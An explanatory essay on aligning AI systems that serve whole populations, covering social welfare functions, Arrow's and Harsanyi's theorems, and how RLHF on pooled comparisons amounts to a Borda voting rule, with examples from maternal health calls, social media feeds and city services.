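# Aligning AI systems that serve a whole population

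## What changes when an AI system answers to a population?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve. Much of the writing about it describes one person and one machine, but many systems in daily use make choices for thousands or millions of people at once. A charity's software picks which mothers health workers will phone this week, a city's software ranks repair jobs and benefit files, and a social media platform's software orders the posts for everyone who opens the app. These people want different things. Most of them never gave the system an instruction, and what it does for one person often changes what is left for the others.

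An assistant is easier to align when it has a single user. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of Tim, who tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon" as he gets ready for a party. He means his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss at 11 p.m. The failure is embarrassing but small, because Tim has a good deal of control. He knows what he meant by the instruction, and he finds out at once what the assistant did. He can hang up, and he can object without competing objections from other users.

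The story contains most of the roles that matter later. Tim is the *principal*, the person or group whose interests the system should serve. The company behind the assistant is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and sets its objective. Tim's boss is an *affected non-user*, someone who bears a consequence of the system without using it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity, such as clicks or cost, that stands in for what people value. If the company judged its assistant by the number of calls it connected, the call to the boss would count as a success. The story has no *population principal*, which is a principal made up of many people who disagree and cannot give one joint instruction.

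Who belongs to such a group is open to dispute. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose that a system with local effects should be aligned with the will of the people it affects, which would include the boss as well as Tim. Operators tend to think of a narrower group, such as their customers or the people registered with them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, separates "shareholders", who build, run, regulate, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", who feel its effects, and expects the most consequential misalignment where the two groups do not overlap.

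### Three systems and the people they serve

**Maternal health calls in India.** The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but the workers cannot phone everyone. In one trial they could reach 300 out of 3,000 mothers in a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that researchers developed with ARMMAN to draw up the weekly call list. It has served more than 350,000 mothers since April 2022. SAHELI ranks mothers by how much a call should raise their future listening. ARMMAN counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and the system maximises engagement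 by this measure. Listening is a proxy for the programme's aim, which is better health. When the ranking is wrong, a mother whom a call would have helped does not get one, and she cannot tell whether she was passed over or the programme never makes calls.

Most large social media platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares or watch time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a post for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Twitter, now X, has since changed the model that makes the predictions, but it still describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The platform sets the objective, but readers bear the consequences of errors, and so may people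 who have never opened the app, if the feed makes the politics around them more hostile.

**City services.** New York requires its agencies to report each year on the tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics in decisions affecting the public. The 2025 report lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Two uses serve as examples here. One system ranks potholes and broken lights for a limited number of repair crews, and another ranks benefit files for a limited number of welfare investigators. The agency sets the objective, usually by turning a legal rule into something a computer can score, and Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, warns that the design choices in that translation often stay invisible. A mistake can leave a street waiting for repairs or make a family answer an investigator's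 questions. The data can also be a poor proxy for what the agency wants to measure. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where arrest records track police activity better than they track crime, so heavily policed districts keep looking dangerous. Repair requests have a similar weakness because they depend on who complains as well as what is broken.

### What happens to instructing, seeing, objecting and stopping

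Tim's instruction was ambiguous, but a population gives no instruction at all. LaCroix points out that as the number of principals grows, the set of preferences they all share shrinks towards nothing, and those that remain are too abstract to program. Everyone may favour fairness, for example, but a city cannot work out from "be fair" which street to repair first. Somebody therefore has to write an objective on the population's behalf. In theory it could be a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's individual welfare into one score for an outcome, but in the three cases above it is a proxy that the operator can measure.

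The effects of the system are also hard for any one user to see. She can't see other people's feeds, or the feed she would have had under a different ranking. To find out what Twitter's ranking did, Milli and colleagues had to recruit 806 users and install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, and asked the participants about both sets. On average, the algorithm's tweets expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A difference of that size is hard to notice by looking at a single feed. Publishing the code may not help much either. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that the partial release of X's code makes its priorities clear, because the role of the AI model inside it remains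 obscure.

The operator knows more than any user does, but mostly about what it measures. ARMMAN's database records how long a mother listened but not whether she took her iron tablets after the birth, so health workers had to phone mothers to find out. Individuals face what Smuha calls the "knowledge gap problem", because a person may not notice a harm, or may notice it but be unable to show what caused it.

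Suppose that she notices and objects. Her objection reaches a learning system as one record among millions. For some systems its smallness is a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, a standard method for protecting personal data in training, requires that a model come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, state the condition as follows, for a training procedure M, two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

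Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, adding one person's record can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. This bound limits both what a snooper can learn about that person and how much that person can change the result. In the theory that Solanki and colleagues build on, a group's guaranteed influence rises with the share of the data it controls, although the noise that privacy methods add also makes coordination harder. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for music recommendation, where altering a single playlist has little impact but a large coordinated group has a real one.

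A user's explicit objection can have less effect than her behaviour, even on her own feed. In November 2026 the European Commission demanded changes to TikTok's algorithm. It found that pressing "not interested" changes little, while the algorithm takes views and likes as signs of interest, as Media.nu reported in *EU kräver ändringar i Tiktoks algoritm* (2026). Many people will not bother to object. Smuha's "threshold problem" is that the harm to each person may be too small to be worth contesting, however large the total.

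Correction is the step that differs most from Tim's case. Tim can explain which Jon he meant without changing how anyone else's phone behaves. But if a mother persuades ARMMAN to add her to this week's list and the number of calls stays the same, another mother has to come off it.

One studied example is algorithmic recourse, the practice of telling people rejected by a model what they could change to be accepted. The advice normally assumes that the threshold for acceptance stays fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that the threshold can move when people compete for limited places. Suppose a training scheme has ten places and the tenth-best applicant scored 70. Everyone below her is told that 70 is enough. If twenty of them raise their scores to 70, thirty people now qualify for ten places, and most of the twenty will be rejected again despite following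 good advice.

Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, measure the loss as a "welfare gap". This is the total gain if each person could have her own best option regardless of the others, minus the highest total possible when every provider has limited capacity. With three people, two places and a gain of 1 for each person who gets in, the ideal total is 3, the feasible total is 2 and the gap is 1. As long as there are fewer places than people, better advice won't close the gap, and neither will spreading the places differently among providers.

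Some corrections are not zero-sum in this way. An investigator who drops a mistaken welfare case early has time for another, and repairing a fault in a ranking model can help nearly everybody. But those are repairs to the system, and a person who appeals her own result does not usually bring them about. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, makes this argument about platforms that remove posts. She argues that giving each user a court-style review of each decision produces "accountability theatre", because the choices that matter come earlier and apply to everyone.

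The remaining option is to stop using the system. A mother can leave the programme and a reader can close the app, but the system keeps running for everyone else, and people who never used it don't have this option. Usually only the operator or the state has the power to shut it down entirely.

### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone?

The operator can instruct the system but the population cannot, so a system can do exactly what its operator asks and still serve the people it affects poorly. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, which means pursuing goals consistent with the operator's regardless of the effects on other people, from *social alignment*, which means pursuing goals consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not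 agree to them and receive no compensation.

Their best illustration uses one recommender system twice. Mark builds it to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he cared about polarisation but left it out of the objective, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he finds out and does not change course. The system is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the damage are the same in both versions, but the diagnosis and the remedy depend on Mark's state of mind, which outsiders can rarely observe. If he is dismayed, he needs a better objective for the system. If he is indifferent, the system already has the objective he wants, and making it more capable may increase the polarisation. Changing his course then takes outside pressure, such as a law, a tax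 or public objection.

An AI system can be socially aligned even if it leaves some people worse off. Korinek and Balwit write that a system that creates a great deal of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs, and that a company's AI can be socially aligned while it takes customers from a rival, because society accepts competition within the law. Under their formal test, a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings of outcomes on which members of a society generally agree. The test is usable because it doesn't require agreement about every outcome, but it can't settle cases where there is no general agreement. Nearly everyone will agree that a city should not skip a district because of its residents' race. But if two streets each want the only repair crew on Monday, there may be no agreed ranking for the system to violate.

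The gap between the two standards varies across the three cases. It looks smallest for ARMMAN, a charity whose purpose is the health of the mothers it calls, so the main worry there is whether listening is a good enough proxy for health. The gap can be large for a platform that earns money from attention, because it has goals of its own. A city agency comes as close as any operator to Korinek and Balwit's ideal benchmark, in which society has a complete set of preferences and runs the system itself, so that social alignment reduces to direct alignment. But residents do not have a complete set of shared preferences, however good the agency's intentions. Korinek and Balwit add that even a perfectly altruistic operator becomes a dictator if she is wrong about what society wants, a risk that grows when no democratic process can correct her.

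### Personalisation and chatbots for everyone

Two other problems also involve one system and many people: personalisation, which means fitting a model to each user's tastes, and making a chatbot acceptable to users with different values, which is a large part of the research on "pluralistic alignment". Both are hard, but in both the system can give different people different answers, an option it lacks when its principal is a population. If a devout user and an atheist ask a chatbot how to plan a funeral, it can help each of them in their own terms, and neither answer uses up anything the other person needs. But ARMMAN's three-hundredth call of the week can go to only one person, and a repair crew that spends Monday on one job can't spend it on another.

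Every reader gets a different feed, but all readers share an environment. The same ranking formula applies to everybody, promoting one post takes attention from another, and people who write for an audience can see what gets rewarded. A platform could show each reader the posts she is most likely to click on and still produce a public debate that few readers would have chosen. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a parallel lesson, that "alignment does not compose", from experiments in which safety training and shared objectives did not reliably make groups of AI agents behave well.

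The boundary is less clear for chatbots than the funeral example suggests. A company usually trains one model for all its users, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of the model's outputs. LaCroix observes that this tends to fit the model to average preferences and to smooth over legitimate differences. Where that happens, the model itself is the shared thing, and one group's judgements shape the answers another group receives.

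## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

Even if an operator wants to serve everyone its system affects and knows how well each option would serve each person, it must still decide how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss. A social welfare function specifies this tradeoff precisely, and different functions can lead to different decisions from the same facts.

An invented district has 100 residents, 80 in a majority group and 20 in a minority. The city's system must choose one of three repair plans. The first two rows of the table give each resident's *utility*, a number for how well the plan serves that person. For now, we assume that all residents share one scale.

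| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each majority resident (80) | 6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Utility of each minority resident (20) | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Total welfare | **500** | 480 | 426 |
| Nash welfare (sum of logarithms) | 143.3 | **156.5** | 144.9 |
| Utility of the worst-off resident | 1 | 4 | **4.2** |
| Residents who like the plan best | **80** | 0 | 20 |

*Total welfare* is the sum of everyone's utility and is highest under plan A. Moving from B to A gives 80 people one point each and takes three points from each of 20 people, a net gain of 20. *Nash welfare* is the product of everyone's utilities. The product of 100 numbers is unwieldy, so the table gives the sum of their natural logarithms, which ranks the plans in the same order. A product depends on proportional changes. Moving from B to A raises the majority's utility by 20% but cuts the minority's by 75%, so Nash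 welfare favours B. *Maximin* ranks plans by the utility of the worst-off resident, which makes C the best. A easily wins a majority vote.

Each rule has a drawback. Total welfare would favour A even if the minority got 0.1 each. Maximin chooses C over B, although the majority loses 64 points while the minority gains 10 and the minimum rises by 0.2. Nash welfare falls to zero if a plan leaves even one resident at zero. Gabriel (2022) argues that AI systems used in society's basic institutions must give particular weight to their effect on the worst-off. That counts against plan A, but it doesn't require maximin, because B also protects the minority fairly well.

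An operator that never chooses a rule for combining people's preferences still ends up using one. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a machine learning system's loss function, the quantity that training minimises, acts as such a rule, often without anyone examining it as one. For example, a health programme that maximises the number of mothers who keep listening is summing across people, as a total welfare rule does, but it counts listening instead of welfare.

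### What rankings alone can settle

The city is unlikely to know anyone's utilities. It could ask residents to rank the options instead, but rankings can fail to produce a collective order. Suppose three residents rank three repair jobs. One ranks them school, clinic, bridge; another ranks them clinic, bridge, school; and the third ranks them bridge, school, clinic. Two residents prefer the school to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the bridge, and two prefer the bridge to the school. Each job loses to one of the others, so if a system compared them pair by pair, its choice would depend on which pair it compared first.

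In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, with more than two options no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
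- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of the others. This condition has the name *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The theorem applies directly to a machine that learns from rankings. A model that gives every option a score always produces a ranking, so it must violate one of the other conditions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that RLHF violates independence, because pooling many people's comparisons amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking.

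Real preferences often have a structure that prevents cycles, so collective choices need not be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm, with hot as his next choice. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it is from his or her favourite temperature. When all voters have preferences of this kind and their number is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the middle voter's favourite, which for the bears is warm porridge. A city's residents might have such preferences if they differ only over how much to spend on roads.

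Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to have people grade each option, for example as "good" or "poor", and rank the options by their median grade. This method meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. But people must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards differ widely, a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

Neither escape helps the minority in the invented district. The vote there has no cycle and ranks the plans A, B, C. The median grade also favours A, because the median resident belongs to the majority. Rankings don't show how much anyone loses. If plan A gave each minority resident 3.9 instead of 1, nobody's ranking would change, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat both cases alike. Nash welfare, however, would switch from favouring B to favouring A, by 170.6 to 156.5.

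### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi started from richer information, namely people's preferences between gambles. His aggregation theorem of 1955 is the main technical argument for having a machine maximise a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with little mathematics. One assumption is that each person evaluates uncertain prospects according to expected utility theory, which means that numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average. Another is that the collective evaluation has the same form. The last is *ex-ante Pareto*: if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The theorem also needs everyone to agree on the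 probabilities. From these assumptions Harsanyi derived the formula

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

in which U(x) is the collective value of outcome x, Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight.

The main step shows that the value of pleasing two people is the sum of the values of pleasing each one alone. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. A coin flip could decide what they get in two ways. In the first, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they like either way, so the two arrangements are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. If the collective value of two coconuts is set at zero, then half the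 value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling both sides gives the result.

A designer who accepts the assumptions has to give up maximin and Nash welfare as the machine's objective. Suppose two people can have a utility of 4 each for certain, or a coin toss that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the toss lowers the minimum utility from 4 to 1 and the product of the utilities from 16 to 9, so a machine that maximised the expected value of either would refuse a gamble that both people want. Defenders of those rules can reply that people have to live with the outcome, not the expectation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes and reject it for gambles. The condition seems more reasonable for a system that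 makes many small decisions, where each person's luck may even out, than for one where a single bad result can ruin someone.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. If each minority resident counts double in the invented district, the totals become 520, 560 and 516, and plan B has the highest. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which member of society she will be, and who gives herself an equal chance of being each of them. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are measured on a common scale, and expected utility theory does not supply one.

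### Can one person's gain be compared with another's?

A preference between gambles reveals how far apart two outcomes are *for one person*, but it doesn't fix the unit or zero point of that person's scale, just as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The city could therefore double all the minority's utilities without contradicting any choice those residents have made. Plan B would then have the highest total. It would also have the highest minimum, because the minority's 4 would become 8 and the worst-off would be majority residents with 5. Nash welfare would still favour B, since multiplying anyone's utilities by a constant multiplies every plan's product by the same factor. But Nash welfare depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to every utility in the original table makes it narrowly favour A, with 269.8 against 269.4.

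Arrow left measures of preference strength out of his framework because it seemed to him "to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Amartya Sen later showed that recording the strength of each person's preferences does not by itself avoid an impossibility result. The strengths must also be comparable between people.

Sen and John Weymark raised the related objection that the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem describe preferences between gambles, and that nothing in the theorem connects them to how well a person's life is going. The sum of these numbers might therefore not be a sum of well-being. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning that Harsanyi's numbers could fail to capture. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of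 the Aggregation Theorem*, start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of individual utilities and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. Neither defence gives a city a way to find the right weights.

Some comparisons are still easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare a person who finds a face mask inconvenient with another who will fall severely ill without it. Few people would call the two interests incomparable. They argue that this judgement rests on ethical reasons, which utility theory does not provide. Operators make such judgements whenever they choose a unit for measuring preferences. If a platform adds up clicks, a reader who clicks fifty times a day counts ten times as much as one who clicks five times.

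### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fixed weights depend on shared beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what happens when beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

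A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't deliver 27 to both. If Alice's share of the weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one third, Bob does, and in between the robot splits the cake. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs, exactly when every action maximises

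w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here Pᵢ is the probability that principal i's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is i's expected utility, also by i's own beliefs. Suppose the weights start equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5 and splitting it scores 10, so Alice gets it all. If the two had shared the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and Harsanyi's formula would have held.

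The policy shifts weight towards people whose predictions come true, and the shift compounds. If one group gave a probability of 60% to each of ten events that then occurred, and another group gave 40%, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about 58 in the first group's favour. This could be hard to defend in a system that serves a whole population, because residents with poor access to information would lose influence for predicting badly, however much they had at stake.

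The unanimity behind the bet is also peculiar, since Alice and Bob agree on the policy only because they hold different beliefs about the cake's colour. They expect 54 between them, but the robot will deliver a total of 30 whatever the colour, and splitting the cake would have delivered 40. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. That assumption may suit two companies negotiating over a shared system, but it doesn't fit thousands of residents who have never compared forecasts.

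Without the bets, the original difficulty returns. The economist Zuber derives an impossibility result for combining preferences, which applies unless everyone, including the decision-maker, maximises expected utility and holds the same beliefs. In practice, operators usually avoid the problem by using one forecast for everybody. ARMMAN's ranking, for example, does not include a mother's own opinion of how much a call would help her.

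### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this effort is misdirected. They argue that preferences are evidence about what people value, and that an AI system should not treat them as its goal. One reason is that developers may ask people the wrong question. For example, most users may say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show whether such a model should exist once the claims of copyright holders count too. Similarly, if most of the people who label a model's outputs as harmful or harmless don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, giving every label equal weight will train the model to treat it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most directly, who also tend to know more about it.

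They also argue, on political grounds, that a single system that estimated and maximised the preferences of all humanity would need an impossible amount of information, and that no developer has an incentive to build it impartially. They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its social role and that the people concerned have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. People might agree on rules like these even if they could never agree on how to rank all outcomes.

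Iason Gabriel takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), where he argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to discover the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They object that following a user's intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify the system's operation. On this view, a minority resident can demand a reason for plan A, and she may not have to accept its higher total as one.

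Agreement on norms also needs a procedure. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technique that puts norms into a model from the process that selects them. Either experts or the public could write a model's principles or supply the judgements for RLHF. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to make a model's output legitimate when people reasonably disagree about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where no agreement exists, a system could follow the norms that people *would* agree on, or each party could run its own system, provided that it has little effect on outsiders.

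Separate systems don't help when there is only one repair crew, and norms leave much undecided when there are 300 calls for 3,000 mothers. Norms could exclude some call lists, such as one that skips mothers because of their religion, and could set a welfare floor below which the system may not push anyone. An enormous number of lists would remain, each better for some mothers and worse for others. "Call the sickest first" would narrow the choice, but it does so by ranking people's claims against each other, which is also what a social welfare function does. Konya and colleagues accept that getting from many people's wills to one decision requires an aggregation function, but they take no position on which one is right.

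The idea of claims suggests a lottery as an alternative to a plain ranking. AI & Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that algorithmic decisions should therefore include some randomness. If one mother's claim to a call is twice as strong as another's, a lottery could give them chances of two thirds and one third. A ranking would give the call to the first mother every week if nothing changed. But the lottery sometimes sends the call where it does less good. Harsanyi's formula never requires such a lottery, since a weighted sum can't be higher for a mixture of two outcomes than for the better of them. A lottery also still requires somebody to decide how strong each claim is.

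Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique is strongest against treating collected preferences as decisive. It doesn't remove the trade-offs from an allocation, and it doesn't rule out every aggregation rule. They see these rules as tools that should be judged by how well they serve standards people have reason to accept.

### Who is on the list?

Arrow and Harsanyi both begin with a fixed set of people, so their theorems apply only after somebody has decided who counts. That decision can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the city's list of 100 residents left out seven children who would fare the same as the minority. With them included, total welfare is 507 under plan A and 508 under plan B, so B now ranks higher, though A would still win a vote among the adults.

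People who don't use a system are easy to omit because it has no data, such as clicks, from which to estimate their interests. Children depend on adults to speak for them. A newborn may have as much at stake in ARMMAN's programme as the mother does, but the weekly data record only whether the mother listened.

The preferences of future residents are even harder to include, because a road or a drain lasts for decades and nobody can ask the people who will use it what they want. The plan may also affect who those people are, since families leave neglected districts and move to well-kept ones. Total welfare can then rise simply because more people move in, while average welfare falls. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "society" in a sense that can include future generations, other societies, animals and the environment, but leaves a systematic account of their claims for later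 work. A vote can't settle whose claims count, because someone must first decide who may vote.

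## What does training on pooled feedback maximise?

A model that learns from the preferences of people who disagree has to combine those preferences, and the training method determines how. This applies to RLHF, which chatbot companies use to train models for very large numbers of people. An operator therefore can't avoid choosing a social welfare function just by asking people what they prefer and training a model on the answers.

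### From many choices to one score

The training data are choices between pairs. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the operator pools many such choices from many people. It then fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers y to another answer z depends only on the difference between the scores:

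P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that minimise the sum, over all recorded choices, of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

This quantity is close to zero when the winner's score is far above the loser's, and large when the winner's score is far below. The operator then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

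The formula doesn't include who made which choice. If 60 people choose one answer and 40 choose the other, the model treats them like one indecisive person who chose the first answer 60% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call this imaginary person a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

### The voting rule inside the training

The fitted scores rank options by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers an option to a randomly drawn alternative:

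Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of P(y beats z)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every option whatever score fits best. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results.

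The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change to any single score can reduce the loss. Calculus shows that this happens exactly when, for every option, the average win rate that the model predicts equals the average win rate in the data:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every option, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

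Suppose 55 people rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. The table compares their preferences with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its majority contests, but the reward model ranks B first because B's Borda score is (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725 and A's is only 0.55. The model matches each option's average win rate but predicts the wrong vote share in every individual contest. For example, it predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do, and more data of the same kind would not change the prediction.

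Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, when people choose without error, an option's Borda score is the average, across people, of the share of other options each person ranks below it. In the example, 45 people rank B above every alternative and the other 55 rank it above half of them, so its score is 0.45 + 0.275 = 0.725. Training on pooled comparisons therefore maximises an average rank, in which everyone's ranking counts equally regardless of how much is at stake for them.

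There is a reasonable case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. Critics object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. An operator might defend either choice, but may never notice making it. Before training, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the rest as noise. Training on that data follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win, and so puts A first.

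Later training can magnify the result. In the idealised case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and k is the strength of the training. B's score exceeds A's by about 0.53, so training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 1.7 when k is 1 and by about 200 when k is 10.

### Near-duplicates and tactical answers

Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. C could be B with a spelling mistake. The 45 people who prefer B to A also prefer the misspelt version to A, and everyone prefers the correct version to the misspelt one. Adding C changes nobody's opinion of A or B, but it gives B an alternative that everyone ranks below it. With nine misspelt copies, B's Borda score would rise to 0.945 while A's stayed at 0.55.

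This matters for chatbots because they can phrase the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the training data is often an accident of sampling. A city could produce the same effect deliberately by asking residents about its favoured plan alongside several slightly worse versions. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang have proposed a correction, described by Halpern and colleagues, that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, so that a cluster counts roughly as one option. But the operator must decide how to measure closeness, and the guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually between similar options, so it would not cover the spelling mistake, a tiny change that everyone notices and dislikes.

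Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also rewards tactical answers. If the 55 supporters of A falsely say they prefer C to B, B's score falls from 0.725 to 0.45 and A wins.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose a change would make 60 people gain 1 each and another 40 lose 5 each. The total effect is 60 − 200 = −140. If everyone chooses without error, the data show only that 60% prefer the change. A method that uses only these data can't distinguish it from a change that makes 60 people gain 5 each and 40 lose 1 each.

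Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a low-income student may never learn how she could afford college.

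Real people are less consistent, and how often they choose an option gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. If each person in the numerical example followed their own Bradley–Terry model, with gains and losses as score differences, the 60 would choose the change 73% of the time and the 40 less than 1% of the time. Only 44% of all choices would favour the change, so the pooled data would correctly count against it. But choice rates barely change once a loss is already large. If the 40 lost 50 each instead of 5, the overall figure would still be 44%.

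Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people choose without error, no method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. They also show that RLHF does get the order right if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each. The grant breaks this condition, because it matters enormously to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

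Operators can ask people to rate each option on a numerical scale instead of just choosing one. An ordinary regression on the ratings converges to the average, so the harmful change above would score −1.4 per person. But the average is meaningful only if one person's 5 is comparable with another's, which is the problem that Harsanyi's theorem left open. People who hold extreme views or exaggerate their ratings would also gain influence.

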